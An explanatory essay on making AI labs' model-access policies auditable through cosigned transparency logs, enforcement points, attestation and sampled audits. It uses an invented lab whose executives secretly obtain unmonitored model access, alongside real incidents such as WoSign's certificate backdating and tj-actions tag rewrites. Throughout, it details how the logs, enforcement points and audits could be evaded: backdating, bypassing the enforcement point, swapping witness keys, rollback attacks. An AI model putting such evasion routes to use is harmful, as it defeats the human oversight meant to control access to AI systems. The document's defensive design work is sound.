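If the lab deletes only the newest version, say version 7 in June, the remaining six are exactly what the log contained in May, so they don't conflict with any earlier checkpoint. The only sign of the deletion is that the log is shorter. A board member who insists on a fresh cosignature would still be safe, because a witness that has seen seven versions won't cosign a log with only six.

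A lab can backdate a rule in two ways. It can insert the rule among older entries, which changes their order in the log and fails the consistency check like any other rewrite. Or it can add the rule at the end of the log with a false start date. All the proofs then pass, and only the dates of the checkpoints can show that the start date is false.

### Dating an entry

The date on a cosignature comes from the witness's clock, so the lab can't choose it. The lab logged an entry sometime between the last cosigned checkpoint without it and the first one with it.

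Suppose that on 20 March the lab wants an emergency rule to appear older than the executives' exception. It logs the rule at 14:20 with a stated start of 09:00 on 1 March. The checkpoint the witnesses cosigned at 14:00 covers five versions, and the one from 15:00 covers six. The lab therefore logged the rule between 14:00 and 15:00 on 20 March, at least 19 days and 5 hours after its stated start.

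This means the lab can't claim that the rule was on record when the executives used the model. The rule might still not be new, because somebody might have drafted it in January, or the lab might have followed it since 1 March without logging it, which would be a hidden change.

A lab can sometimes backdate a rule by less than an hour without being caught. If it logs a rule at 14:50 and says the rule began at 14:05, no checkpoint contradicts the claim. A stated start of 13:55 would be caught, because the 14:00 checkpoint lacks the rule. For a change logged at a random moment, the chance of exposing a rule backdated by *d* minutes is *d*/60, for any *d* up to 60. But a lab that logs the rule just before a checkpoint can reliably backdate it by almost an hour. More frequent checkpoints would shrink that margin with little extra work.

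Scheduled cosignatures stop the lab from passing off an old checkpoint as current, and they also limit how far it can backdate a rule. If the lab had asked for cosignatures only when it added a version, its last checkpoint before 20 March would date from 5 March, and it could have dated the emergency rule 6 March without contradicting any checkpoint. A long witness outage would allow the same backdating. Readers therefore have reason to treat any date that falls in a gap between checkpoints as unproven, particularly if the lab caused the gap.

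Some witnesses may also lie about the time. If readers require four cosignatures out of five and want to allow for two dishonest witnesses, they should use the third-earliest date on the first checkpoint that contains the entry. At least one of the three earliest dates comes from an honest witness, so the entry existed by the third. For the same reason, they should use the third-latest date on the last checkpoint without the entry.

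### Which version was in force at a given minute?

In June, the board member asks who could use the model at 15:30 on 4 March. An auditor can answer in four steps:

1. Find the last checkpoint that the witnesses cosigned before 15:30 and the first one after it. Both have four versions, so version 4 was the newest on record.
2. Read the start and end times in the entries, because the newest version may not have started yet. Version 4 applied from 09:00 on 3 March to 09:00 on 5 March.
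3. Check the text and salt of version 4 against its entry, and the entry against the 15:00 checkpoint.
4. Look through the later entries for any that claim to apply to 4 March.

If the last step finds a rule the lab logged on 20 March, the auditor should report it separately. The rule may show what the lab thinks should have applied, but it can't have authorised a request made on 4 March.

The checkpoints can't always show which rule was in force at a given minute. If the lab logs an urgent change at 14:20 with immediate effect and an executive uses the model at 14:30, the 14:00 and 15:00 checkpoints can't show whether the change came before the request. The lab could avoid this by having new permissions start only when the witnesses have cosigned them. The rule in force at any minute would then be the newest one in the latest cosigned checkpoint. Removals of access should be an exception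 and take effect at once. Entries should also give times in UTC to prevent disputes over the date of a late-night change.

### Emergency changes logged afterwards

Sometimes an honest lab can't log a change before making it. Suppose an intruder breaks in at 02:00 while the log is offline, and the security team gives two outside investigators access to an unreleased model. The team logs the change at 11:00 with a start time of 02:00. The checkpoints show only that the entry is up to nine hours late, and they would show the same if an executive had used the model overnight and invented an emergency in the morning.

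A deadline for late entries limits how far a lab can backdate an invented one. With a 24-hour deadline, an executive could still cover up last night's use, but the lab couldn't respond to the board's question in June by adding an emergency rule dated March. The deadline should therefore be shorter than the time it usually takes before anyone asks questions.

Twenty-four hours is a generous deadline for logging an emergency change. It would be better to require a short notice within an hour and the full entry within a day. The notice could be a salted hash of the emergency order, which sets out who gets access to what. The hash is 64 characters long, so the lab could text it to the auditor without relying on the log. This would commit the lab to the order's contents before it knew how the emergency would turn out. The full entry should be marked as late and give the times of both the decision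 and the logging. If the lab misses the deadline, the board should treat the change as unauthorised until somebody has investigated it.

The lab could also log a standing emergency rule in advance, stating who can declare an emergency, what access this allows, and when the access expires. Then only the declaration would be logged late. Version 7 is such a rule, but it lets the chief executive waive monitoring. A standing rule is safer if it lets no one turn off monitoring.

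Certificate logs have a comparable deadline, usually 24 hours, for publishing the certificates they have promised to record. In April 2025, the Yeti 2025 log was struggling to keep up. One participant in the discussion *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (2025) took the exchange as a tacit admission that temporarily refusing new certificates was better than missing the deadline. A lab whose log is overloaded could likewise stop granting new access until the log catches up, and log late only in real emergencies.

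### How investigators caught WoSign

Backdating by WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, is well documented. Industry rules banned new certificates based on SHA-1, an old hash method, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date after the deadline. But certificate authorities chose the start date, so WoSign could issue a certificate in January 2016 and date it December 2015.

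*WoSign and StartCom*, an investigation report by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, identifies 62 suspicious certificates, all dated 20 December 2015 in Chinese time, a non-working Sunday. WoSign's staff normally issued this type of certificate by hand, and the times on the others followed office hours closely enough to show a lunch break. The times on these 62 were spread across all 24 hours.

Six of them also contained timestamps from external Certificate Transparency logs. WoSign had to obtain these timestamps before it could sign the finished certificates, so the certificates can't be older than the timestamps. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the stated start dates, and three fell in January, after the ban. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with such timestamps in total, and none of the others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

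The order of entries in WoSign's own log was another clue that certificates had been backdated. According to an earlier revision of Mozilla's list of the company's problems, the entries ran roughly in date order up to one from 31 December 2015, which was followed by 64 certificates dated 20 December. (Mozilla's counts differ slightly between documents.) A backdated rule in a lab's log would stand out in the same way, because it would come after entries with later dates.

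Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* also describes a researcher observing the backdating directly. In July 2016, he changed one setting in a request to StartCom, a certificate authority that WoSign had bought, and received two new SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015.

WoSign conceded that it had wrongly issued the two certificates that the researcher obtained and the six with outside timestamps, which it blamed on delays and a software bug. It insisted that the rest were genuine. It later admitted to backdating 64, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject the two companies' new certificates. It says their representatives denied the allegations until the data proved them.

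The outside timestamps gave cryptographic proof for only six of the 62 certificates. Those six had timestamps because Google's Chrome browser required them before it would display a company's verified name. For the rest, investigators had to rely on patterns across hundreds of certificates. A lab's access policy might have only one suspicious version, with no pattern to find, so an outside timestamp would have to be compulsory for every entry.

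### Rewritten version labels in software

Programmers mark releases in git with tags, which are labels such as "v1.3.1" that point to a particular saved change. Anyone with sufficient permissions can move a tag to different code and keep its name, which is very close to rewriting version 4 without changing its number.

Boychenko's *Go Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes a malicious package for the programming language Go that imitated the popular database BoltDB and contained a back door that let the attacker run commands on users' computers. Go's module mirror, which keeps copies of packages, saved the malicious version in November 2021. The attacker then changed the version's tag on GitHub to point to harmless code. People who inspected the package on GitHub saw nothing wrong, but Go's standard tools still installed the malicious copy from the mirror.

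Boychenko's colleagues at the security company Socket could compare the mirror's saved copy with the one on GitHub, but the deception had gone undetected for more than three years. The mirror also kept distributing the malicious version, because it never replaces a saved package. Boychenko still considers this permanence a net benefit, since it also prevents an attacker from quietly replacing good code. An outside copy of an AI lab's policy would likewise do little to expose a changed rule until somebody compared it with what other people see.

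In the tj-actions attack of March 2025, an attacker used a stolen credential to change what a program's old version tags pointed to. The program lists changed files, and more than 23,000 code repositories ran it automatically. At 16:57:45 UTC on 14 March, all 361 of its version tags became malicious, according to Esler's *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (2025). The tags now pointed to new code that exposed users' passwords and keys, so projects that requested an old version by its tag ran the malicious code instead.

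Sharma's *Harden-Runner detection* (2025) explains that the security company StepSecurity discovered the attack by noticing the program contacting an unexpected internet address, rather than through a log of tags. Once people looked, the tags showed clear evidence of tampering, since versions released years apart all pointed to the same commit. Users could have protected themselves by requesting the program by its full commit hash, as Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) recommends. The hash would in effect have been an outside copy of the fingerprint, and moving the tag would not have affected them.

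The attacker had obtained the credential through an earlier, stealthier rewrite. On 11 March, somebody moved the "v1" tag of another program, reviewdog/action-setup, to malicious code at 18:42 UTC and moved it back at 20:31. This resembles the invented lab's versions 4 and 5, except that it took less than two hours. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for organisations on its free plan. An outsider who recorded the tag every hour would have caught the change at 19:00 and 20:00, but one who recorded it daily at midnight would have missed it.

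The technique has since become more sophisticated. In March 2026, an attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of a tool for running the security scanner Trivy, and the malicious versions remained available for about 12 hours, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026). *Trivy act IV*, an analysis of the attack, reports that the attacker copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original commits. But each forged commit was dated 2021 or 2022 and listed a commit from March 2026 as its predecessor. The attacker could choose the dates, but removing the link to the newer commit would have exposed the forgery in another way, such as a mismatch with the original hash.

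### Logs that broke by accident

A discrepancy doesn't always mean fraud. Certificate logs have failed many times, usually for apparently innocent reasons. *Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023) reports that Cert Spotter, a monitoring service, had never found a log failing to publish a certificate as promised, although it had caught logs violating other requirements.

On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring detected a fault in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. O'Brien's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021) traces it to one wrong bit in the hash of a single entry among more than 65 million. Chrome stopped relying on the log because DigiCert couldn't repair it. DigiCert had already signed a root that depended on the wrong hash, so it couldn't correct the hash, and finding a certificate to match it would have meant breaking SHA-256.

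*How CT Logs Fail* identifies the error by taking the correct hash, changing each of its bits in turn, and finding that one of these changes gives the hash in the tree. This also shows that nobody had rewritten the entry by substituting another certificate. A different certificate's hash would differ in about half of its 256 bits, and the chance of it differing in exactly one is 256/2^256, or 1 in 2^248. The test can't show whether a hardware fault or a person changed the bit.

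Corruption is less serious if somebody has a good copy. In March 2022, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt investigated incorrect timestamps in its Oak 2022 log. According to its incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022), a scan found 3,483 entries out of order. Staff compared them with a mirror run by Google, identified 370 as corrupted, and retrieved the correct data for all of them within half an hour. If a lab restored entries this way, readers wouldn't have to trust the mirror, because they could check each restored entry against an old checkpoint.

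An exposed signing key is harder to assess. In May 2020, attackers used a flaw in server-management software to break into another DigiCert log, CT2. Rowley's *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (2020), DigiCert's first report, says the attackers, who were running other services on the machines, didn't seem to realise they had access to the key. DigiCert still treated every promise the log had signed after the break-in as suspect. It first put the cut-off at 7 p.m. on 2 May, and later at 5 p.m. (DigiCert, 2020).

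A thief with the key could have signed promises with earlier dates, so the cut-off is only as reliable as the outside evidence for it. If the board finds two conflicting checkpoints, a dishonest lab could also claim that somebody stole its key and signed one of them. This excuse is weak if the witnesses cosigned both checkpoints before the supposed theft, or if the lab mentions the theft only after the board has found the conflict. A lab should have to report an exposed key at once and replace it.

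Chrome retires a broken log whatever the cause, and it requires promises from more than one log so that a single failure matters less. It "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior", O'Brien writes in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (2020), which deals with the CT2 break-in. When databases failed beyond repair in two more of DigiCert's logs in September 2022, DeBlasio's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (2022) set a cut-off date for promises from them. Chrome also retired Yeti 2025 in July 2025, as Ibarra Lopez's *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (2025) announced.

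### If the lab says it has lost its log

Suppose the lab announces in June that a storage failure has destroyed its log. It starts a new log with a new name and signing key, and enters versions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, which it says are the ones it could recover. The witnesses have no earlier checkpoint for a log with this name, so they cosign it. All the cosignatures date from June, which the lab attributes to the restart. It says the missing versions, 4 and 5, were spelling corrections.

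The last checkpoint of the old log disproves part of this story. It shows that there were seven versions, and anyone can use it to test a supposed recovery, because only the seven original entries will reproduce its root. But if the lab says that versions 4 and 5 are gone, the checkpoint can't restore them. Someone outside the lab would need to have a copy of the entries, and the auditor would need the texts and salts.

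A log's shutdown is a particularly risky time. In January 2022, while DigiCert was shutting down an old log called CT1, the log briefly came back online and published 1,780 more entries, all about a week old. *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* reports that Google's mirror and the search site crt.sh both missed them. Anyone who had stopped watching after the shutdown announcement would have missed them too. There is no sign that DigiCert was hiding anything, but a lab could use similar confusion to add a backdated rule unnoticed.

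Laurie and colleagues included a section on shutting down a log in the 2021 specification of Certificate Transparency. An AI lab would also need rules for what comes next, and it should agree on them with its witnesses before anything goes wrong:

- At least two outside organisations mirror every entry and check their copies against each new checkpoint. The commitments hide the wording of the rules from them.
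- To close a log, the lab announces a date, stops adding entries and has the witnesses cosign a final checkpoint. The mirrors keep watching until they have it.
- A new log starts with all the old entries in their original order, so that its root at that size matches the final checkpoint. The next entry explains the restart.
- If the log breaks before the lab can close it, the last cosigned checkpoint counts as the final one. The lab must enter any later changes again, as late entries.
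- Witnesses refuse to cosign a replacement that doesn't meet these conditions.

A log with a wrong bit, like Yeti 2022, can't meet the third condition exactly, because the original entries no longer produce the signed root. The lab would have to keep the old log readable and let the mirrors confirm that a single bit accounts for the difference.

These rules also give a lab less reason to sabotage its own log. If it did, the mirrors would still have the entry for version 4, and the lab would have to put that entry in the new log, even if outsiders could never prove the damage was deliberate.

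## Would a rule that never entered the log be caught?

A transparency log cannot reveal a rule that the lab never entered in it. Outsiders have two other ways to catch one: the enforcement point can reject any policy without proof that it is in the log, and auditors can check a sample of real access decisions against the logged policy. Both methods depend on software that the lab runs, and neither covers access that bypasses the enforcement point.

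Suppose the invented lab never logs version 4, and an administrator gives the three executives their two days of unmonitored use by changing the cloud permissions directly. Every inclusion and consistency proof still verifies, and honest witnesses cosign every checkpoint, because nobody has altered an entry. The hourly cosignatures even support the lab's story, since they show that the logged policy did not change that week.

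Kamimura (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a related kind of log in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft that proposes a common format for recording when an AI system refuses to generate something. The draft cites a January 2026 incident in which Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. In the August 2026 revision, Kamimura writes: "An AI system that bypasses logging entirely cannot be detected by this mechanism alone." Preventing that, according to the draft, requires other tools, such as attestation. Kamimura submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, so it is not an IETF standard. A newer revision followed in October.

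The draft's format can expose a less thorough cover-up. The AI system records each request before deciding whether it is safe, and afterwards records exactly one outcome, so that:

`requests = refusals + generations + errors`

A request without an outcome is either still in progress or a sign that a record is missing. A lab could treat requests for access in the same way. Anyone who wanted to hide the executives' use of the model would then have to suppress the record of the request as well as the outcome.

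Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, set out similar limits for records of messages between organisations' AI agents. Evidence from a log shows that somebody committed a message, but not that the recipient got it or handled it correctly. A witness's signature supports only the checkpoint. Likewise, proof that version 3 is in the lab's log does not show that the enforcement point applied that version.

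### Rejecting policies that are not in the log

The lab could design the enforcement point to load only logged policies. To bring version 4 into force, the lab would have to send it the policy text and salt, the log entry, an inclusion proof, and a cosigned checkpoint. The enforcement point would then do the following:

1. It hashes the salt and the text, and checks that the result matches the commitment in the entry. If the entry has separate commitments for different parts of the policy, it checks each one.
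2. It uses the inclusion proof to compute a root from the entry, and compares this with the root in the checkpoint.
3. It checks the lab's signature on the checkpoint and counts the valid cosignatures, rejecting the checkpoint if there are fewer than the quorum, such as four out of five.
4. It checks that the cosignatures are recent, and that the log is no smaller than at the last checkpoint it accepted.
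5. It checks that the entry is the newest one for this policy and that its start time has arrived.
6. If everything passes, it applies the new policy. Otherwise it keeps the current one and records the failure.

The fifth step prevents the lab from reusing an old policy. If the lab had logged version 4 in March, that version would have a valid inclusion proof forever. Without this step, the lab could load it again in August, give the executives another two days of unmonitored use, and add nothing to the log. If the log contains only one policy, the newest version is the last entry, and the inclusion proof shows an entry's position. If the log contains several policies, the enforcement point also has to read any later entries.

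With these checks in place, the lab must either log version 4, which leaves permanent evidence, or bypass the enforcement point. In the example, the administrator bypassed it by changing the cloud permissions, which the storage service applied without consulting the enforcement point.

The lab could close that route by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to the enforcement point. An administrator who opened the storage folder would then find unreadable files. The enforcement point would release the key to a server only when the logged policy allowed it.

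Urgent removals of access would still take effect without cosignatures, but removing a name from a list does not always reduce access. For example, removing an executive's name from the list of accounts the lab monitors weakens supervision. The enforcement point should therefore accept only one kind of unlogged command, an order to refuse a particular account.

### Who could alter the enforcement point?

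Several groups could disable these checks. Programmers write the software, other staff approve and build each release, and administrators install it and choose its settings. Whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the machines.

Changing the settings may be easier than changing the code. If an administrator replaced the five witnesses' public keys with five of the lab's own, the unmodified software would accept cosignatures that the lab had made itself.

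In Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype, four settings determine whether the checking software requires witness signatures, proofs of consistency and two other kinds of evidence. If an administrator leaves a setting blank, the software does not require the corresponding evidence. They warn that passing a weaker set of checks does not establish compliance with the policy the parties originally agreed. A lab's enforcement point should refuse to start if its witness list or quorum is missing, and the lab should log changes to both.

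The lab could also enter each release of the enforcement software in a transparency log, as Google does with its Android apps. But the lab could still install a release that it never logged, just as it could enforce a rule that it never logged. Outsiders therefore need evidence of what the machine is running.

### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process is roughly as follows:

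1. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware to the enforcement program.
2. The enforcement program generates a private key and a public key.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the public key, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
4. An auditor checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of releases that outsiders have inspected.

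If the enforcement program then signs its decisions with its private key, the auditor can tell which software made them. The auditor should also send a random number for the machine to include in the signed statement, so the lab cannot reuse an old statement.

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's administrators cannot read or change. It also helps if the software has a reproducible build, meaning anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. Without one, the auditor knows the program's hash but not what the program does.

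An attestation covers only what the machine has measured. If the enforcement program loads its witness list from a separate file, the measurement or a signed statement from the program has to include that list. An attestation also covers only one machine, so it can't show whether the lab has another server running the same model without an enforcement point.

### Google's log of data policies

Google runs a system much like an enforcement point tied to a log, although it protects phone data rather than AI models. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe how it lets Google calculate statistics from people's data without seeing any individual's data. They designed it to block misuse by Google's own data scientists and administrators. If the people who write its software or access policies make a mistake or act dishonestly, the data may not be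 protected, but outsiders should be able to detect the problem.

Google uses the system in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to find common words missing from the dictionary. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

In this system, an access policy specifies which programs may process a phone's data, in what order, and how many times. For example, one program might select words from each person's data, and a second might count them and add random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The policy could let each program read its input only once.

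A separate program holds the keys that decrypt the data. Google calls it the "ledger", but it is a key service, not a transparency log. The public log is Rekor, which belongs to the Sigstore project. Using the method added to the paper in March 2025, the system works as follows:

1. Google signs the hash of each access policy and of each layer of the key service's software. It publishes these signatures, called endorsements, in Rekor.
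2. The phone receives an access policy, the key service's public key and attestation, the endorsements, and proof that they are in Rekor.
3. The phone checks all of these, and checks that the policy is compatible with its own settings. If any check fails, it doesn't upload the data.
4. If the checks pass, the phone encrypts its data in a way that binds the data to that policy, then uploads it.
5. A program that wants to process the data asks the key service for the key. The key service checks the program's attestation against the policy, records the use, and releases the key only if the policy allows it.

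Google can't apply a more permissive policy to data it has already collected, because the encryption ties the data to the original policy. The phone only needs to check the key service, which checks the other programs that will handle the data.

Eichner and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which each phone compares the policy with a list of approved hashes and records what it accepted. A researcher could inspect one phone's record, but might have to inspect every phone to be sure that none had accepted a different policy. With Rekor, observers can watch the log for new entries signed with Google's endorsement key. Phones reject any policy that isn't in the log, so the log contains every policy that a phone could accept.

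If a phone checks that a policy is in the log before sending data, an unlogged policy gets no data from that phone. Google can still log a bad policy, but outsiders can then see it.

The policy also doesn't have to specify every detail. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google extends the system to Recorder, its audio recording app, where a language model sorts transcripts into topics. Developers can change the model's instructions often, because the random noise protects individuals whatever the developers ask. An AI lab could leave less unspecified, because if its policy left membership lists open, it could widen access without adding a log entry.

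### What Google's system still relies on

The phone accepts a signature from Rekor's operator as proof that an entry is in the log, so anyone who controlled the operator's key could approve a policy that the public never saw. Google can't do this alone, because an independent non-profit operates Rekor. But Google and the operator could do it together, or an attacker could steal the key. If phones also required cosignatures from a quorum of witnesses, the operator's key would no longer be enough.

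As of the paper's March 2025 update, Google was also the only party endorsing policies. The design allows phones to require endorsements from several parties, including an independent auditor, but Google's production system didn't use this option, which the paper describes as a promising area for future work. Unlike a witness's cosignature, an auditor's endorsement would mean that someone independent had read the policy.

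The hardware is another weakness. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the processor, flaws in its design, and side channels (indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes). Lagzdin and Ramage describe their guarantees as "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs" (trusted execution environments).

Attestation also doesn't cover the software on the phone. Google publishes the code that performs the checks, but the apps containing it may be proprietary, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce the finished app from the source. An app update that removed the checks would defeat the system on phones that installed it, although researchers could examine the new version.

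### Apple's and Google's private AI servers

Apple uses a similar method for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The servers that handle them, described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, are supposed to keep users' data inaccessible to anyone else. According to a passage from Apple reproduced on the forum of the German technology site ComputerBase, the company enters each release of the server software in a public log. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software matches a logged release.

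Outsiders can examine both the server software and the device code that checks the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing the releases, verifying the log's consistency, and running the server software on a Mac. Apple has also published source code for the component that enforces the log check on users' devices, according to SecurityWeek. It separately commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that sets up the servers.

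In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware it uses. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so compromising one vendor shouldn't be enough to fake an attestation. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

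A ledger of hardware would help an AI lab's auditors, who need to know which machines should be producing attestations. But the lab could leave a machine out of the ledger, just as it could leave a rule out of the log.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, gives outsiders less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any requests. But Google's internal systems check the servers' attestations and give a secret key to those that pass. The user's phone then checks that the server has the key. At the launch in November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

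Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. They concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. For example, its central authorisation system could issue false credentials to a modified server that copied users' requests elsewhere. The consultants thought this risk was unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the data.

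They found several problems with the log and the instructions for auditing it:

- The demonstration data skipped the check that entries were in Rekor, apparently leaving auditors to do this by hand.
- The instructions didn't explain how to validate the keys that sign the software, so a program signed with an attacker's key could pass.
- Auditors needed Google to give them access to its internal systems.
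- Some settings that affect security might not be in the log.
- Google identified each set of signing keys by joining three fields with spaces and hashing the result. If the fields could themselves contain spaces, two different sets could have the same hash.
- A checking tool repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a false message that the software was valid.

Google said that it had fixed the checking tool and that its audit method was still in development. Anderson and colleagues did not find that anyone had exploited these problems. But a lab's policy log could have the same weaknesses. For instance, if its witness list were among the unlogged settings, an auditor could verify every program and still miss that the lab had replaced the witnesses.

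### Who could refuse inside a lab?

Apple and Google need data that is on the user's device, and the device doesn't send that data unless the server can show that it is running approved software. The companies also write the device's software, but independent researchers can buy and examine the phones it runs on.

An AI lab doesn't need a user's data to run its own model. It owns the weights, the servers and the enforcement point, so all the equipment that could reject an unlogged rule belongs to the lab. The executives can order the staff to replace the enforcement point if it rejects version 4.

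An auditor who requested an attestation while the altered software was running would see an unfamiliar hash. But if the lab installed that software on 3 March and removed it on 5 March, attestations from 2 March and 6 March would both look normal. To expose such a change, though not prevent it, the enforcement point should send a fresh attestation every hour, and the lab should have to explain any that are missing.

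Even without an outside veto, these measures make a secret exception harder to arrange. An administrator acting alone could no longer create one by changing a permission. The executives might need help from a programmer, the people who approve software releases, and somebody to explain the missing attestations, any of whom could refuse or talk. The protection is stronger against one dishonest employee than against an organisation whose leaders want to break the rules, as NCC Group also concluded about Google.

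The lab could split the key that decrypts the weights between the enforcement point and an outside organisation, which would release its part only to software with an approved attestation. The lab then couldn't start an altered enforcement point without the organisation's cooperation. But an outage at the organisation could stop the lab's work, and the arrangement would fail if the lab kept an unencrypted copy of the weights.

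Google's systems can also be stricter because Google could tolerate losing some keyboard statistics. Its key service keeps the record of past uses together with the decryption keys, so an administrator who restarts it to erase the record also destroys the keys. A crash could also destroy them, which is why Google runs several copies of the service. A lab couldn't risk losing its weights, so it would need a backup of the key, and whoever controlled the backup could bypass the enforcement point.

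Restarting the enforcement point could also help a dishonest lab if the software lost its record of which checkpoints it had received. An administrator could set the machine's clock back to 4 March and load version 4 with its old cosignatures. Eichner and colleagues call this kind of trick a rollback attack, and they note that reliable time is hard to get inside a trusted execution environment. After a restart, the enforcement point could send each witness a random number to sign along with the latest checkpoint, so an old reply would contain the wrong number.

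Emergencies create a similar conflict. Google says its staff can't get administrative access to user data even in a "break glass" emergency, when normal restrictions would usually be lifted. Ruling out emergency access is easier for a service that discards the data at the end of each session than for a lab whose engineers have to repair and study its models.

### Checking a sample of decisions

Auditors can also look for hidden rules in the record of who got access. For each request, the enforcement point would record the requester, the model, the time, the outcome, and the hash of the policy it applied. Kamimura's draft has an optional field for the policy, with "content-safety-v2" as an example. A lab should make this field compulsory and fill it with a hash instead of a name, because the lab could change the rules without changing the name.

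A program can compare every hash in the decision records with the log, so this check doesn't require sampling. If an honest enforcement point applied an unlogged version 4, the records would contain a hash that the log lacks. But the check would miss a dishonest enforcement point that applied version 4 and recorded the hash of version 3.

To catch that, an auditor has to work out whether version 3 would have allowed the request. Version 3 requires two approvals and monitoring, so the auditor would ask for evidence of the approvals and the monitoring. The lab might forge the second approval, and the auditor would have to contact the supposed approver to find out. This takes time, so auditors would probably check only a sample.

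Let *q* be the share of recorded decisions made under a hidden rule, and *s* the number of decisions the auditor samples at random. The chance that one sampled decision was not made under the hidden rule is 1 − *q*, so the chance that the whole sample misses it is (1 − *q*)^*s*. The chance of catching at least one such decision is therefore:

`1 − (1 − q)^s`

Suppose the lab records 50,000 decisions in a quarter, including 50 on requests by the executives under the hidden rule. Then *q* is 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one of the 50, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

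| Share of decisions under the hidden rule | 300 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 3/*q* samples, as long as that is a small share of all the decisions. Sampling becomes impractical if the executives use the rule only a few times. If they made five requests out of 100,000, the auditor would have to check about 45,000 decisions.

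The auditor could sample more efficiently by concentrating on the most dangerous access. If only 2,000 of the 50,000 decisions concerned the unreleased model, the executives' 50 requests would make up 2.5% of them, and 120 samples would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor could also check every request by a senior executive, since there would be far fewer.

These figures depend on every access having left a record and on the auditor recognising a violation. The lab must also commit to the full list of decisions before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could remove the executives' requests or invent approvals for them. One solution is to put the decision records in their own log, have witnesses cosign a checkpoint, and only then draw the random sample.

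The auditor could also compare the number of recorded decisions with a separate count. If the enforcement point approved 49,000 requests but the servers running the models answered 49,050, the lab would have to explain the other 50. The signatures Anthropic has begun adding to its internal token traffic might help with such a count if they cover every server and different people control the two records.

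### Access that bypasses the enforcement point

Somebody with a copy of the weights on another machine, or direct access to a server that runs the model, can use the model without going through the enforcement point. There may then be no decision to sample. In that case, the hidden rule's share of recorded decisions is zero, and the auditor can't find it by sampling, however many samples they take.

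Someone with legitimate access could also submit requests on behalf of a person who has none. The requests would be recorded, and the logged policy would allow them, but the record would name the wrong person.

Suppose the three executives used a separate copy of the model on a server the auditor didn't know about. The policy log, the attestations and the decision records could all be genuine and complete, yet contain no trace of that use. The auditor would need other evidence, such as unexplained use of computing power, a record of the weights being copied, or a report from an employee.

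## Who would read the log, and how soon would they notice a bad rule?

An outside auditor with the full text of the policy could notice a bad rule within hours if software alerts them to changes that weaken supervision. Without such a reader, the rule could go unnoticed in an accurate log for months. Witnesses would not prevent this, because they only protect against a false history.

Suppose the invented lab logs version 4 honestly on 3 March, every witness cosigns, and the three executives begin their unmonitored use of the model. If nobody reads the entry until the board member asks about it in June, the evidence will have been in the log for three months without anyone acting on it.

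A late reader can still find version 4, because the lab can't remove it. But an auditor who checks the log once a week has only a 29% chance (two days in seven) of checking while the exception is in force. If they check after it ends, they can ask the executives what they did, but it is too late to stop them.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

In one well-documented case, nobody read the Certificate Transparency logs carefully enough. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

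An attacker with one of these certificates, its private key and the ability to intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and entered the wrong addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

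Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) describes three of them as precertificates, drafts that authorities normally log before issuing the final version, so they had probably been public from the start.

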